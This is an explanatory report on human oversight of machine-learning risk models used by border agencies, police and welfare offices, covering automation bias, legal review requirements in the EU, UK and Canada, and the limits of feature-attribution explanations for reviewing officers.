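# Can people meaningfully oversee machine-learning models? What it takes from officers and from the models

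## What does it mean for a person to oversee a machine-learning model?

Human oversight of a machine-learning model means that at least one person watches what the model produces, judges it, and can change or stop the result. Border agencies, police forces and welfare offices use these models to select people for closer attention, and the laws that allow this usually require an officer to check the selection.

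In a typical case, the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) uses a tool called the Traveller Compliance Indicator, which gives officers at land crossings a real-time summary of the data on each traveller and flags those at higher risk of breaking border rules. CP24's *Border agency expands use of tool to identify 'higher-risk travellers'* (2025) reported that the agency had run a pilot at six crossings since 2023 and planned a full roll-out by late 2027. The agency's spokesperson said that the indicator "does not replace officer judgement". Ebrahim Bagheri, a University of Toronto professor who works on responsible AI, replied that officers will probably defer to it anyway. He was describing automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output, or the absence of one, with too little independent checking. Both statements can be true, because an officer can have the power to decide but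 seldom use it.

### How a model produces an alert

In this report, a model is a program that scores cases using a rule derived from past data rather than written by hand. Developers start with old cases whose outcomes they know. For a border, these might be several years of traveller records, each listing the traveller's route, time spent abroad, earlier crossings, earlier violations, and whether an officer found anything. The Canadian indicator draws on five years of traveller data, according to Moving2Canada, a website for newcomers.

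A training procedure gives each fact about a person a starting weight, scores every old case, measures how far the scores are from the real outcomes, and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. It repeats this until further adjustment stops helping. In the simplest models, the score is a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, converted to a number between 0 and 1, where the x's are the facts and the w's are the learned weights. Larger models stack many such sums, so an officer can't look up what any single weight means.

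Records of past cases can be misleading because they show contraband only where officers searched. If developers count everyone whom officers let through without a search as compliant, a group that officers searched more often will show more violations in the data even if it commits no more of them. A model trained on that data will then keep selecting that group for more searches. Bagheri raised the same concern about the Canadian tool.

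Somebody has to choose a threshold for the score. If a score is at or above the threshold, the program issues an alert, which is an output that singles out a person for attention. If the score is below it, nothing happens. Either result can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Traveller breaks the rules | Traveller complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Correct alert | False alert (false positive) |
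| **No alert** | Missed case (false negative) | Correct silence |

The false-positive rate is the number of false alerts divided by everyone in the right-hand column. It can differ greatly from the share of alerts that are false when few people break the rules. Lowering the threshold moves people from the bottom row to the top in both columns, so the agency misses fewer offenders but stops more innocent travellers. Which mistake matters more depends on the job. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, illustrates this by comparing a bank that wrongly flags a legitimate payment as fraud with a clinic that fails to detect a breast cancer.

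An officer who reviews alerts sees only the cases in the top row of the table, so no review, however good, can recover a missed case.

### One traveller, from booking to examination

The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), an independent watchdog, shows the whole path in Canada's screening of air passengers in its *Review of Air Passenger Targeting by the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA)*.

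Suppose a woman books a flight to Toronto. Before she lands, the airline sends the agency her passport and flight details together with her Passenger Name Record, the file that the airline keeps on her booking. The agency received such data on 33.9 million travellers in 2019–20. A program compares her data with a set of "scenarios", which are combinations of indicators that staff consider risky. The ingredients include age, gender, nationality, time spent abroad and travel patterns, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Scenario Based Targeting of Travelers* (2017) records. If she matches every indicator in one scenario, the program selects her. (Officers also select passengers by hand, by reading through flight lists.)

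Staff write these scenarios, so the scenarios are not a model in the sense above, but a learned score would fill the same role. The agency already uses one for goods. CBSA's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for its export dashboard describes a tool that compares new export declarations with historical records and gives officers a risk probability for each shipment.

A targeting officer now takes over and queries government databases, looks through social media and other open sources, and may ask American border authorities what they know. The officer does this to see whether the initial suspicion can be ruled out, which the agency calls "negation". If it can't, the officer issues a "target", a notice that briefly describes the suspected risk to colleagues at the airport. When the woman arrives, a border services officer questions her, can search her luggage or phone with a manager's approval,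 and decides what happens next.

Only 15 percent of the passengers selected for the full assessment in 2019–20 became targets, so targeting officers do drop many people. We can't tell from this figure whether they dropped the right ones, and it includes both passengers the program selected and passengers officers picked by hand. Still, a targeting officer can consult databases and has some time before the plane lands, while an officer at a land crossing has only the indicator, the documents and the driver to go on.

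People can also oversee a model at other points in the process. The targeting officer is a "human in the loop", as engineers and lawyers call it, because the passenger goes no further until a person agrees. A "human on the loop" instead watches the stream of alerts and steps in when something looks odd, such as forty alerts suddenly coming from one holiday flight. Or a manager may leave single cases alone and decide whether to use the program at all, where to set the threshold and what the totals may look like. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, calls this "human in command" and gives the example of a program that awards pay rises. Somebody checks that the overall results stay within a set level of parity, without reviewing individual rises.

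In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that effective oversight often needs people in several positions at once: some who correct single outputs in real time, some who retrain or redesign the system when its results drift, and some who enforce the legal rules. The common phrase "human in the loop" doesn't distinguish between such roles. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* presents the work of Melanie Fink, a scholar of European law, who points out that the phrase can refer to an engineer at the training stage, a civil servant reading individual outputs, or someone who can stop the system.

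The human's position in the process also determines whose cases a human reviews. ETIAS is the EU's travel authorisation for visitors who need no visa. Under the ETIAS regulation, the system issues the authorisation automatically when its checks find nothing, and officers in a national unit handle the other applications (Palmiotto, 2024, *When Is a Decision Automated?*). Officers therefore handle every refusal but don't review applicants whom the checks wrongly clear.

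Palmiotto also describes a British tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels between 2015 and 2020, partly by nationality. Officers gave the riskier groups more scrutiny. When two organisations challenged the tool in court, the Home Office answered that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them. This defence was weak, because the risk level had already determined how closely an officer would examine the application. The Home Office withdrew the tool before the hearing.

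### What there is to check

An officer who wants to check the alert about the woman flying to Toronto could look into her circumstances, how the program arrived at its output, or how such alerts have turned out. These are separate tasks, and being good at one helps little with the others.

To check her case, the officer tests the suspicion against evidence the program did not have. The officer can do this without knowing how the program works, for example by asking why she bought a one-way ticket the night before and learning that she is going to a funeral.

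Checking the reasoning means asking what drove the score, for example an earlier customs violation or the traveller's nationality. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty in a 1983 essay that EDPS quotes at length. She wrote that organisations install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure it is doing the job well. The operator cannot follow the computer's steps in real time and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She was writing about industrial automation, though, and a border officer can open the suitcase to check, while a plant operator may have no equivalent.

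The record over many cases provides information that no single case contains. The Canadian agency keeps some of the relevant figures. CBSA's *2026 to 2027 Departmental Plan* reports that, over the three latest reported years, officers found something 13.7 to 17.3 times as often when they selected travellers for a goods examination as when they examined travellers at random. The random examinations make this comparison informative because they show what officers would find without any selection. The same plan sets a goal that at least 18 percent of examined traveller targets lead to a result. If the agency just meets this goal, officers find nothing in 82 of every 100 examinations of targeted travellers. Both figures reflect people and programs working together, so neither measures how well a model performs on its own.

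Some faults appear only when many decisions are reviewed together. NSIRA found that the national-security scenarios each combined different indicators, but that taken together they fell largely on one profile of passenger. An officer handling one match at a time could not have noticed this. Such a review also requires adequate records. Canada's rules on passenger data require a terrorism or serious-crime concern, but in a sample of 59 targets that began with hand selection, NSIRA could clearly infer one in only 29. CBSA's own study of how it treats different groups, *Evaluation of travellers processing through a GBA+ lens*, encountered data limitations and systems that it could not easily link.

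When there are too many cases to read, an office can review a sample. EDPS accepts this as practical but warns that the review usually happens after the decision has taken effect, and that errors in cases outside the sample go uncorrected.

### Meaningful and effective oversight

EDPS separates two words that people often use interchangeably. Oversight is "meaningful" when the person takes an active part that improves decisions, with the power and the position to do so, and is more than a procedural formality. It is "effective" when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, above all by preventing harm or making treatment fairer. The definitions overlap, since both mention better decisions. It helps to pull them further apart. Meaningful oversight, from here on, is review by someone able and willing to change the outcome on informed grounds. Effective oversight is review that measurably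 improves outcomes. The first describes the reviewer's situation, and the second is a claim about results that somebody has to test. (Courts and data protection authorities have their own tests of "meaningful" intervention.)

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help each person got. Advisors had the formal authority to override it, but they had heavy caseloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. An advisor's approval under these conditions adds very little to the algorithm's decision.

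Reviewers can also be free to reject a model's recommendations and still not make the outcomes fairer, as happened in experiments the EU's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some participants received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that design. The EDPS reports that participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and that they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

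In principle, review can also do some good without being informed. If nearly all of a model's alerts are false and each one does real harm, an office may reduce that harm by discarding half of the alerts at random.

### Why have a person there at all?

*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) finds three arguments in the literature that tie human oversight to fairness. A person may catch the system's errors and biases. A person can also consider individual circumstances, as when a teacher learns that a failing pupil is caring for siblings at home. Finally, a person can be held responsible for the decision, which software cannot be because it has no legal personality and nothing to lose. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives a longer list that also includes keeping things running when the system fails and protecting the dignity of the people it affects.

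These purposes have different requirements. To correct errors, the officer needs information that the model lacks, or better judgement about the same information. To fit a decision to the person, the officer needs time to listen and some freedom to depart from the usual result. Answerability requires real control, because an officer without it just takes the blame. According to Leiden University's account, Fink thinks people are poor at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs but quite capable of giving someone a hearing. If that is right, an officer who fails to catch errors could still be worth having to listen to the people affected.

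Standards for successful oversight vary just as much. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding levels: taking over when the system breaks down, detecting its wrong outputs, and working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. There is also no settled way to prove that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments.

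The question "Can people oversee these models?" is too vague to answer without specifying the task, the person and the standard. The task might be dismissing a false alert, hearing a traveller out or noticing a skewed pattern across thousands of cases. The person matters because an officer at a land crossing, a targeting officer with databases and an auditor with the full record are in very different positions. The standard might be only that the officer could have said no, or that fewer people come to harm than if the officer had not been there.

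## What do laws require of the reviewing officer?

Some laws require only that a person take part in a decision, while others list what that person must be able to do. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world and sorted them by the principle each one stressed. Twenty, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the machine's output. The remaining seven, which Green ranks as the strictest, require "meaningful" human input.

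The counts don't show how common each approach is worldwide, because Green deliberately included documents about two controversial kinds of American risk assessment, which make up ten of the fourteen discretion documents. One such assessment is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Northpointe, the company behind it, told staff to override the score where they thought it appropriate. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing, reasoning that they would exercise discretion over each defendant. Such discretion allows an official to disagree with the score but doesn't require anyone to check it.

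### Rules against decisions by machine alone

Most of the twenty laws and bills in the first group resemble Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate a decision that it needs for a contract with the person, or one to which the person has explicitly consented, but the person can then ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A legislature may also authorise automation, provided the law contains suitable safeguards, and public bodies mostly rely on this exception.

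Article 22 clearly applies when a welfare office's software stops someone's benefit without any official looking at the case. A border alert is harder to classify. If it leads to a ten-minute luggage search, the effect may not be significant enough for Article 22 to apply, and if an officer decides on the search, the decision isn't solely automated, at least on paper. Green notes that a person usually makes the final decision in high-stakes public systems, so many of the most disputed systems fall outside rules limited to solely automated decisions.

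The Law Enforcement Directive, a companion law to the GDPR, covers authorities when they prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The same border officer may therefore work under the GDPR when examining a visa and under the directive when looking for smuggled drugs. Article 11 of the directive requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention. Consent is not an exception here, which makes sense because a suspect is rarely free to refuse.

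Article 11 also bans profiling that results in discrimination based on sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or health. This ban applies whether or not an officer reviews the output. The listed kinds of sensitive data don't include nationality, which border authorities often use to select people.

### When the score is already the decision

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which one organisation produced a score and another acted on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it answered in general terms and kept the weights secret. It also argued that only its customers, the lenders, made decisions.

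The Court disagreed. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the woman couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how the score was produced.

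After this ruling, an office can't rely only on its officers' formal power to decide, because how they use the score also matters. This reasoning would make it harder for the Home Office to defend its visa tool by saying that it merely allocated applications to officers. But the Court didn't set a numerical threshold for "strongly". If officers confirm 99 of every 100 alerts, they probably draw strongly on them, although careful officers could confirm just as many if the model were very accurate. Canada's targeting officers, who dropped about 85 percent of the passengers selected for full assessment, would be in a much better position if European law applied to them.

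The SCHUFA case concerned private lending under the GDPR. The judgment didn't extend its reasoning to police scores, but a court could do so because the Law Enforcement Directive uses similar wording.

### Canada's rule on the final decision

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal agencies to first complete a questionnaire called an algorithmic impact assessment, as the border agency did for its export dashboard. The answers place the system on one of four levels, based on how serious its effects are and how easily they can be reversed.

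At the directive's two lower levels, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At the two upper levels, the 2021 version quoted by Green requires "specific human intervention points" and says "the final decision must be made by a human". However, an official who approves whatever appears on the screen has still made the final decision in the ordinary sense. The directive also covers tools that only assist an official's judgement, so it applies to many systems that Article 22 leaves out.

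American bills vary more. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, an overview from the Social Science Research Council's Just Tech programme, lists some that forbid businesses from "solely relying" on AI and some that require a human as the "final" decision-maker. Others call for "significant oversight", "meaningful review" or "affirmative review". It is often unclear whether a person takes part from the start or only when someone appeals.

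### When does a person's involvement count?

European regulators recognised that an office could avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click "approve". Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities therefore require oversight that is more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and the competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which covers both the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive, quotes the guidelines' bluntest sentence: "the controller cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". (The controller is the organisation responsible for the data.)

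An officer can have authority without competence, or the reverse. The Polish employment advisors whose managers forbade overrides lacked authority in practice, however well they knew their clients. A new recruit who has written authority to override but doesn't know what a typical false alert looks like lacks competence.

Green finds that the stricter documents also say the reviewer should understand how the algorithm reaches its results, but that none of them defines "meaningful" precisely. Washington State's law on facial recognition perhaps comes closest, describing meaningful human review as review by trained people who have the authority to alter the decision. It doesn't specify how thorough their review must be.

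Under UK data protection law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This test is in Article 22A of the UK GDPR, which section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added when it replaced Article 22. It has applied since 5 February 2026, the date set by *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026*. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Scoring travellers for risk is clearly profiling, so an agency that does it must consider how much of the decision came from the score.

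The same reform also made it easier to automate decisions. EU law bans significant decisions made by machine alone, with some exceptions, whereas UK law now allows most of them if the organisation provides safeguards. The UK still bans them, with narrow exceptions, when they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Article 22C of *Rights of the data subject* lists the safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the result. A person might therefore not be involved until after the decision, when someone asks for human intervention.

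The 2025 Act doesn't define "meaningful", as *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, by the law firm Kennedys, notes. Article 22D instead lets a government minister make regulations declaring that certain kinds of case do, or do not, have meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to rule out rubber-stamping or to approve a fairly superficial check.

Sections 50A to 50D of the Data Protection Act 2018 set parallel rules for the police. The police can withhold the usual safeguards if, for example, informing a suspect would prejudice an investigation. They must then reconsider the automated decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

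The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* that these rules apply only when a system makes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO gives the example of employers who use software to score job applicants. Managers are meaningfully involved if they consider the candidates and make the final choice, but they must do this for every candidate, including those with low scores. Helping to design the scoring system is not enough.

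This requirement is easier to meet at a border than in hiring. A high risk score harms the traveller, so an agency that reviews every alert reviews every harmful output. An employer who reads only the top-scoring applications leaves every harmful decision unreviewed, because low scores harm applicants.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 September 2026, describes the UK's legal landscape as "patchy and confused" and calls for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee wrote that having a person somewhere in the process does not by itself amount to "meaningful human involvement or intervention". It argued that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

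Independence in this sense is a stricter test than authority and competence, because a well-trained officer with full power to override an alert may still start from it and look for reasons to agree. Tom Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds in *Human rights in the loop* (2026) that the reviewer needs the practical power to act on an independent judgement within the time available.

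The committee's proposals are recommendations, so they don't change what an officer must do now. The government had two months to reply. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, it made no commitments by that deadline.

### The EU AI Act's list of abilities

The EU's AI Act of 2024 describes the reviewer's role in the most detail. Apart from its outright bans, its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for policing, migration and border control, and for deciding who receives public benefits. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. For example, a border agency might deploy a system that a software company provides.

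Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The people whom the deployer assigns to this job must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

- **Understand and monitor the system (a).** They must understand its relevant capacities and limitations and be able to spot anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. A border officer would presumably need to know which kinds of traveller the model tends to flag wrongly.
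- **Remain aware of automation bias (b).** This matters especially when the system gives information or recommendations to a person who then decides.
- **Interpret the output correctly (c).** For example, a risk score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean that the traveller has an 80 percent chance of carrying contraband. It may mean only that she scored higher than most people.
- **Refuse or override (d).** In any particular situation, they must be able to decide against using the system, or to disregard or reverse its output.
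- **Stop the system (e).** They must be able to interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. For a national screening tool, this would normally be a job for a supervisor, since stopping it affects every traveller.

Article 14 places these duties mainly on the provider, who must supply a system that makes the five abilities possible. It doesn't directly oblige an officer to use any of them. The requirement on automation bias is especially limited because it covers only awareness, and a person can be aware of a tendency and still give in to it.

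Article 26 also requires the deployer, here the agency, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The agency would breach this duty if it gave the job to untrained staff, or if it punished reviewers for using their formal power to override the model.

Article 14 requires more than one reviewer for remote biometric identification, which compares a face or another bodily feature with a database to find out who someone is, typically without their active involvement. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

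The word "separately" matters because two reviewers catch more false matches when their mistakes are independent. Suppose each reviewer rejects 60 percent of false matches. With independent mistakes, both will accept 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of false matches, whereas a single reviewer would accept 40 percent. The benefit shrinks if the second reviewer can see that the first has accepted the match, or if the same close resemblance fools both.

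However, the requirement for two people doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Officers are most likely to encounter such a match in these fields. An agency can't exempt itself without a basis in law, but a national legislature can remove the second reviewer for the whole police force. When police use the system to search recorded material, such as old camera footage, Article 26 still forbids them to base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output.

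### When the AI Act's duties begin

As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 don't yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days earlier through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The EU said it did this because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

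| Type of high-risk system | Date on which Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for listed uses, including policing, borders and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems in products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities already on the market or in service before the relevant date above | 2 August 2030, or earlier if their design changes significantly |

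A border agency that begins using a risk model in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before it had to comply, as long as it didn't significantly change the model's design. AI components of the EU's large migration and security databases, including the ETIAS travel authorisation system, have a separate deadline of 31 December 2030 if they are in service before August 2027.

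A more general duty to promote "AI literacy" among staff has applied since February 2025, but the same regulation weakened it. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Until Article 26 applies, the AI Act therefore doesn't require an agency to show that a particular reviewing officer is competent. Data protection law already applies, however, and if an agency claims that human review takes a decision outside Article 22, the officer must meet the regulators' test of authority and competence.

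### How well must the officer perform?

The rules differ considerably in what they require of a reviewer, as a comparison of the main ones shows.

| Rule | When must a person take part? | What must that person have or do? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and Law Enforcement Directive Article 11 | In significant decisions, unless an exception applies | The articles set no conditions; regulators require authority, competence and attention to all relevant data |
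| UK rules | From the start for most decisions using sensitive data; otherwise on request if the decision was automated | Involvement must be "meaningful" for the decision not to count as solely automated |
| Canada's directive (2021 version) | In decisions with high or very high impact | Make the final decision |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | Whenever a high-risk system is in use | Have five abilities, plus competence, training, authority and support |
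| AI Act check on biometric identification | Before any action, with two people unless the law exempts the field | Verify and confirm the match separately |

None of these rules sets a catch rate, the share of the model's errors that a reviewer must correct. They also don't limit how many alerts an officer may handle in an hour or require agencies to test their officers on cases with known answers. EU law on airline passenger data goes somewhat further, because the EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that authorities must give reviewers objective criteria.

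Article 15 of the AI Act, by contrast, requires the model itself to have an appropriate level of accuracy. Providers must state the model's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. An agency could thus know that a model flags 2 percent of innocent travellers but have no figure for how many of those false alerts its officers dismiss.

A lawyer could argue that Article 14 already contains a standard for results. It requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and that oversight aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If trained officers regularly missed a system's mistakes, it would be hard to argue that they could oversee it effectively. Another lawyer could reply that the provider only has to make effective oversight possible and isn't responsible for how an agency's staff perform. The Commission has to publish guidelines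 on Articles 14 and 26, which could settle the question.

Legislatures have reasons to avoid fixed numbers. Green thinks people can't reliably do what these policies require, but he accepts that many policies sensibly use standards whose meaning depends on context. A single catch rate for facial recognition, benefit fraud and customs searches would make little sense. In some of these fields, an agency can't calculate the rate because it never learns which of the people it stopped were innocent.

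An agency could train its officers, give them written authority to override, and find after a year that they had confirmed every alert, including hundreds that later proved false. Regulators could treat this as evidence that the review was a token gesture, and a court following the SCHUFA ruling could conclude that the score was the real decision. If the officers had instead dismissed one false alert in twenty, the agency would have a better defence, but no current rule states whether that would be enough.

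## Can an officer check a model whose reasoning cannot be followed?

An officer reviewing an alert may see only a score or a red flag. Even with the whole calculation on the screen, a large model can combine hundreds of facts about a traveller in ways that nobody could follow. The legal scholar Janneke Gerards, in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), notes that the EU's highest court held this opacity against the use of such models to screen air passengers. As an argument, the objection runs like this:

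1. To check a model's output, an officer must know why the model produced it.
2. Complex models give no reasons that a person can follow.
3. Officers therefore cannot check the outputs of complex models.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. But officers can check many outputs without knowing the reasons for them, and complex models can come with reasons of a sort. Predictions about what a person will do are harder to defend, because they raise a problem that remains even when the officer fully understands the model.

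### Checking the answer without the reasons

People often check answers they could not have worked out themselves. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses the example of a maze. Finding a way through may take a long time, but if a program draws a route, anyone can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. They need to know what counts as a valid route, but not how the program searched for one.

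A reviewing officer can check some outputs, but for others, nothing available on the day could show whether they are right.

| Output | What would settle it | Can the officer get it before deciding? |
|---|---|---|
| This traveller is the wanted man in the photograph | Fingerprints, identity records | Usually |
| This passport is a forgery | A physical examination, the issuing authority's records | Usually |
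| This claimant earns more than he declared | Payslips, bank statements | Yes, if the office waits for them |
| This suitcase contains drugs | The contents of the suitcase | Only by searching it |
| This visitor will overstay her visa | Whether she leaves on time | No |
| This suspect will reoffend | What he does over the following years | No |

Suppose a welfare office's model flags a man who declared an income of €900 a month because it estimates that he earns €1,400. The officer asks for his bank statements, which show €900 every month and a single payment of €6,000 from a former employer to settle an old wage dispute. Spread over twelve months, that payment accounts for the whole €500 difference, so the officer only has to look up how the benefit rules treat a one-off payment. The officer would do the same whether the model had used three facts or three hundred. EDPS gives conflicting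 income records as an example of a case that an automated welfare system should hand to a person, which makes sense because a person can ask for the documents.

This kind of checking can be slow. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which people with a background in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. The participants had a sample solution and 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many checked every test individually, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to know more about how the AI reached its marks, partly to focus on the mistakes it was likely to make. Understanding a model can therefore help a reviewer decide which answers to check, even when the reviewer doesn't need that understanding to check a particular answer.

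A check may also be able to show that an alert was right but not that it was wrong. If an examiner finds that someone has replaced the photograph in a passport, the alert was right. If the examiner finds nothing, the passport may be genuine or the forger may be skilled.

A border officer can verify an alert about drugs in a suitcase by searching it, because the alert concerns the present. But a careful review should spare an innocent traveller that search. By the time the officer knows the alert was false, the traveller has missed her connection and strangers have gone through her clothes. A review before the search has to rely on weaker evidence, such as her travel history and her answers to questions.

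### Why predictions are different

In 2017 Durham Constabulary, a police force in northern England, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. According to the EDPS, the rating influenced whether officers charged a suspect or released them onto a rehabilitation programme.

Suppose such a tool rates a 24-year-old man as high risk. The officer can confirm that the two earlier convictions on his record are his, and can find out facts that weren't in the tool's data, such as that he started a job last month and has moved in with his sister. These checks are worth doing and may change the officer's estimate. But if 60 of every 100 people with his rating go on to reoffend, no document or phone call can establish that day whether he is one of the 60.

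An officer who knew the tool's reasons still couldn't be sure its recommendation was right. Fok and Weld describe two loan applications with identical details, for which an AI makes the same recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so the recommendation was wrong in one case. Because the reasoning was the same in both, nobody could have found the error by studying the reasoning.

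Even the outcome may not show whether the rating was right. If the man joins the rehabilitation programme and stays out of trouble, the tool may have been wrong about him, or the programme may have worked.

People often review each other's forecasts, and a doctor giving a second opinion may improve on the first without being able to see the future. But a second opinion is a new forecast. It improves the decision only if the second person knows something useful that the first did not, or weighs the same facts better, as sometimes happens. *A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (2025) reports a randomised trial of a risk score for workers who decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. The workers' judgement reduced the scrutiny that the algorithm alone would have brought on some groups of families. Nobody could verify the predictions, so the workers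 did not do this by checking whether each one was true. The law also required supporting evidence from outside the algorithm before the agency could investigate such an allegation, so a high score was not enough.

### What reasons can a complex model give?

The second premise needs some qualification, because developers have methods for showing what raised or lowered a particular score. The most common are feature attributions, which give each fact about a person a number for how much it contributed to the score. An officer might see a bar chart in which an earlier customs violation has a long bar and a one-way ticket has a shorter one.

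Many of these charts use Shapley values, a method from the theory of cooperative games. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, give the formula for the contribution of fact *i*:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of facts, the sum runs over every set S of facts that doesn't include *i*, and v(S) is the score that the model would give on average if given only the facts in S. This amounts to revealing the facts to the model one at a time, noting how much the score changes when fact *i* appears, and averaging that change over every possible order.

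Suppose a model uses only two facts about a traveller, a one-way ticket and an earlier violation. The average score is 0.10 when neither fact is known. The ticket alone raises it to 0.30, the violation alone raises it to 0.40, and both together raise it to 0.80. The ticket adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its contribution is the mean, 0.30. The violation adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its contribution is 0.40. The two contributions add up to 0.70, the difference between this traveller's score and the average.

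If the violation turns out to belong to another woman with the same name, an officer can see from the chart that the score depended heavily on a mistake. But the chart doesn't show how much the mistake changed the score. Subtracting the violation's bar leaves 0.40, whereas the model would give 0.30 if it were given only the ticket. The results differ because the two facts together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, and a single number for each fact can't show that.

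The numbers also depend on how a developer withholds a fact from the model. The developer can replace it with zero, an average, or values taken from other people, and each choice can produce a different chart. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents models for which even exactly calculated scores mislead about which facts matter. It also reports that SHAP, the popular software for producing these scores, only approximates them.

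An attribution also doesn't show whether a fact has any sensible connection with the offence. Gerards imagines a model that links terrorism with late booking, frequent visits to the airport toilet and messages in a certain language. An officer who learns that toilet visits added 0.2 to a passenger's score knows what raised the score, but still doesn't know whether to suspect the passenger.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how much people learn from such explanations. The researchers gave 200 participants graphs with highlighting to show which part a simulated AI had used to sort each graph into one of two classes. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, the participants predicted how the AI would sort 20 new graphs. Guessing would get half of them right. Participants averaged 69 percent correct when the highlighting was perfectly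 placed, but only 54 and 53 percent when it overlapped the correct part by 70 and 55 percent, respectively.

Only 37 of the 200 participants could describe the AI's actual rule, including 14 of the 51 who saw perfect highlighting. Yet in the two groups with the worst highlighting, about four in ten said they understood how the AI worked. The graphs were artificial, so participants had no experience to draw on. A customs officer looking at familiar facts might do better, but an officer who feels that an explanation has made things clear could still easily be wrong.

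### Models simple enough to read

An agency can avoid approximate explanations by using an inherently interpretable model, one whose whole rule a person can read. It might give three points for an earlier violation, two for a ticket bought the day before departure and one for an unusual route, and issue an alert at five points. The officer can see exactly why a traveller reached five and which facts, if wrong, would cancel the alert.

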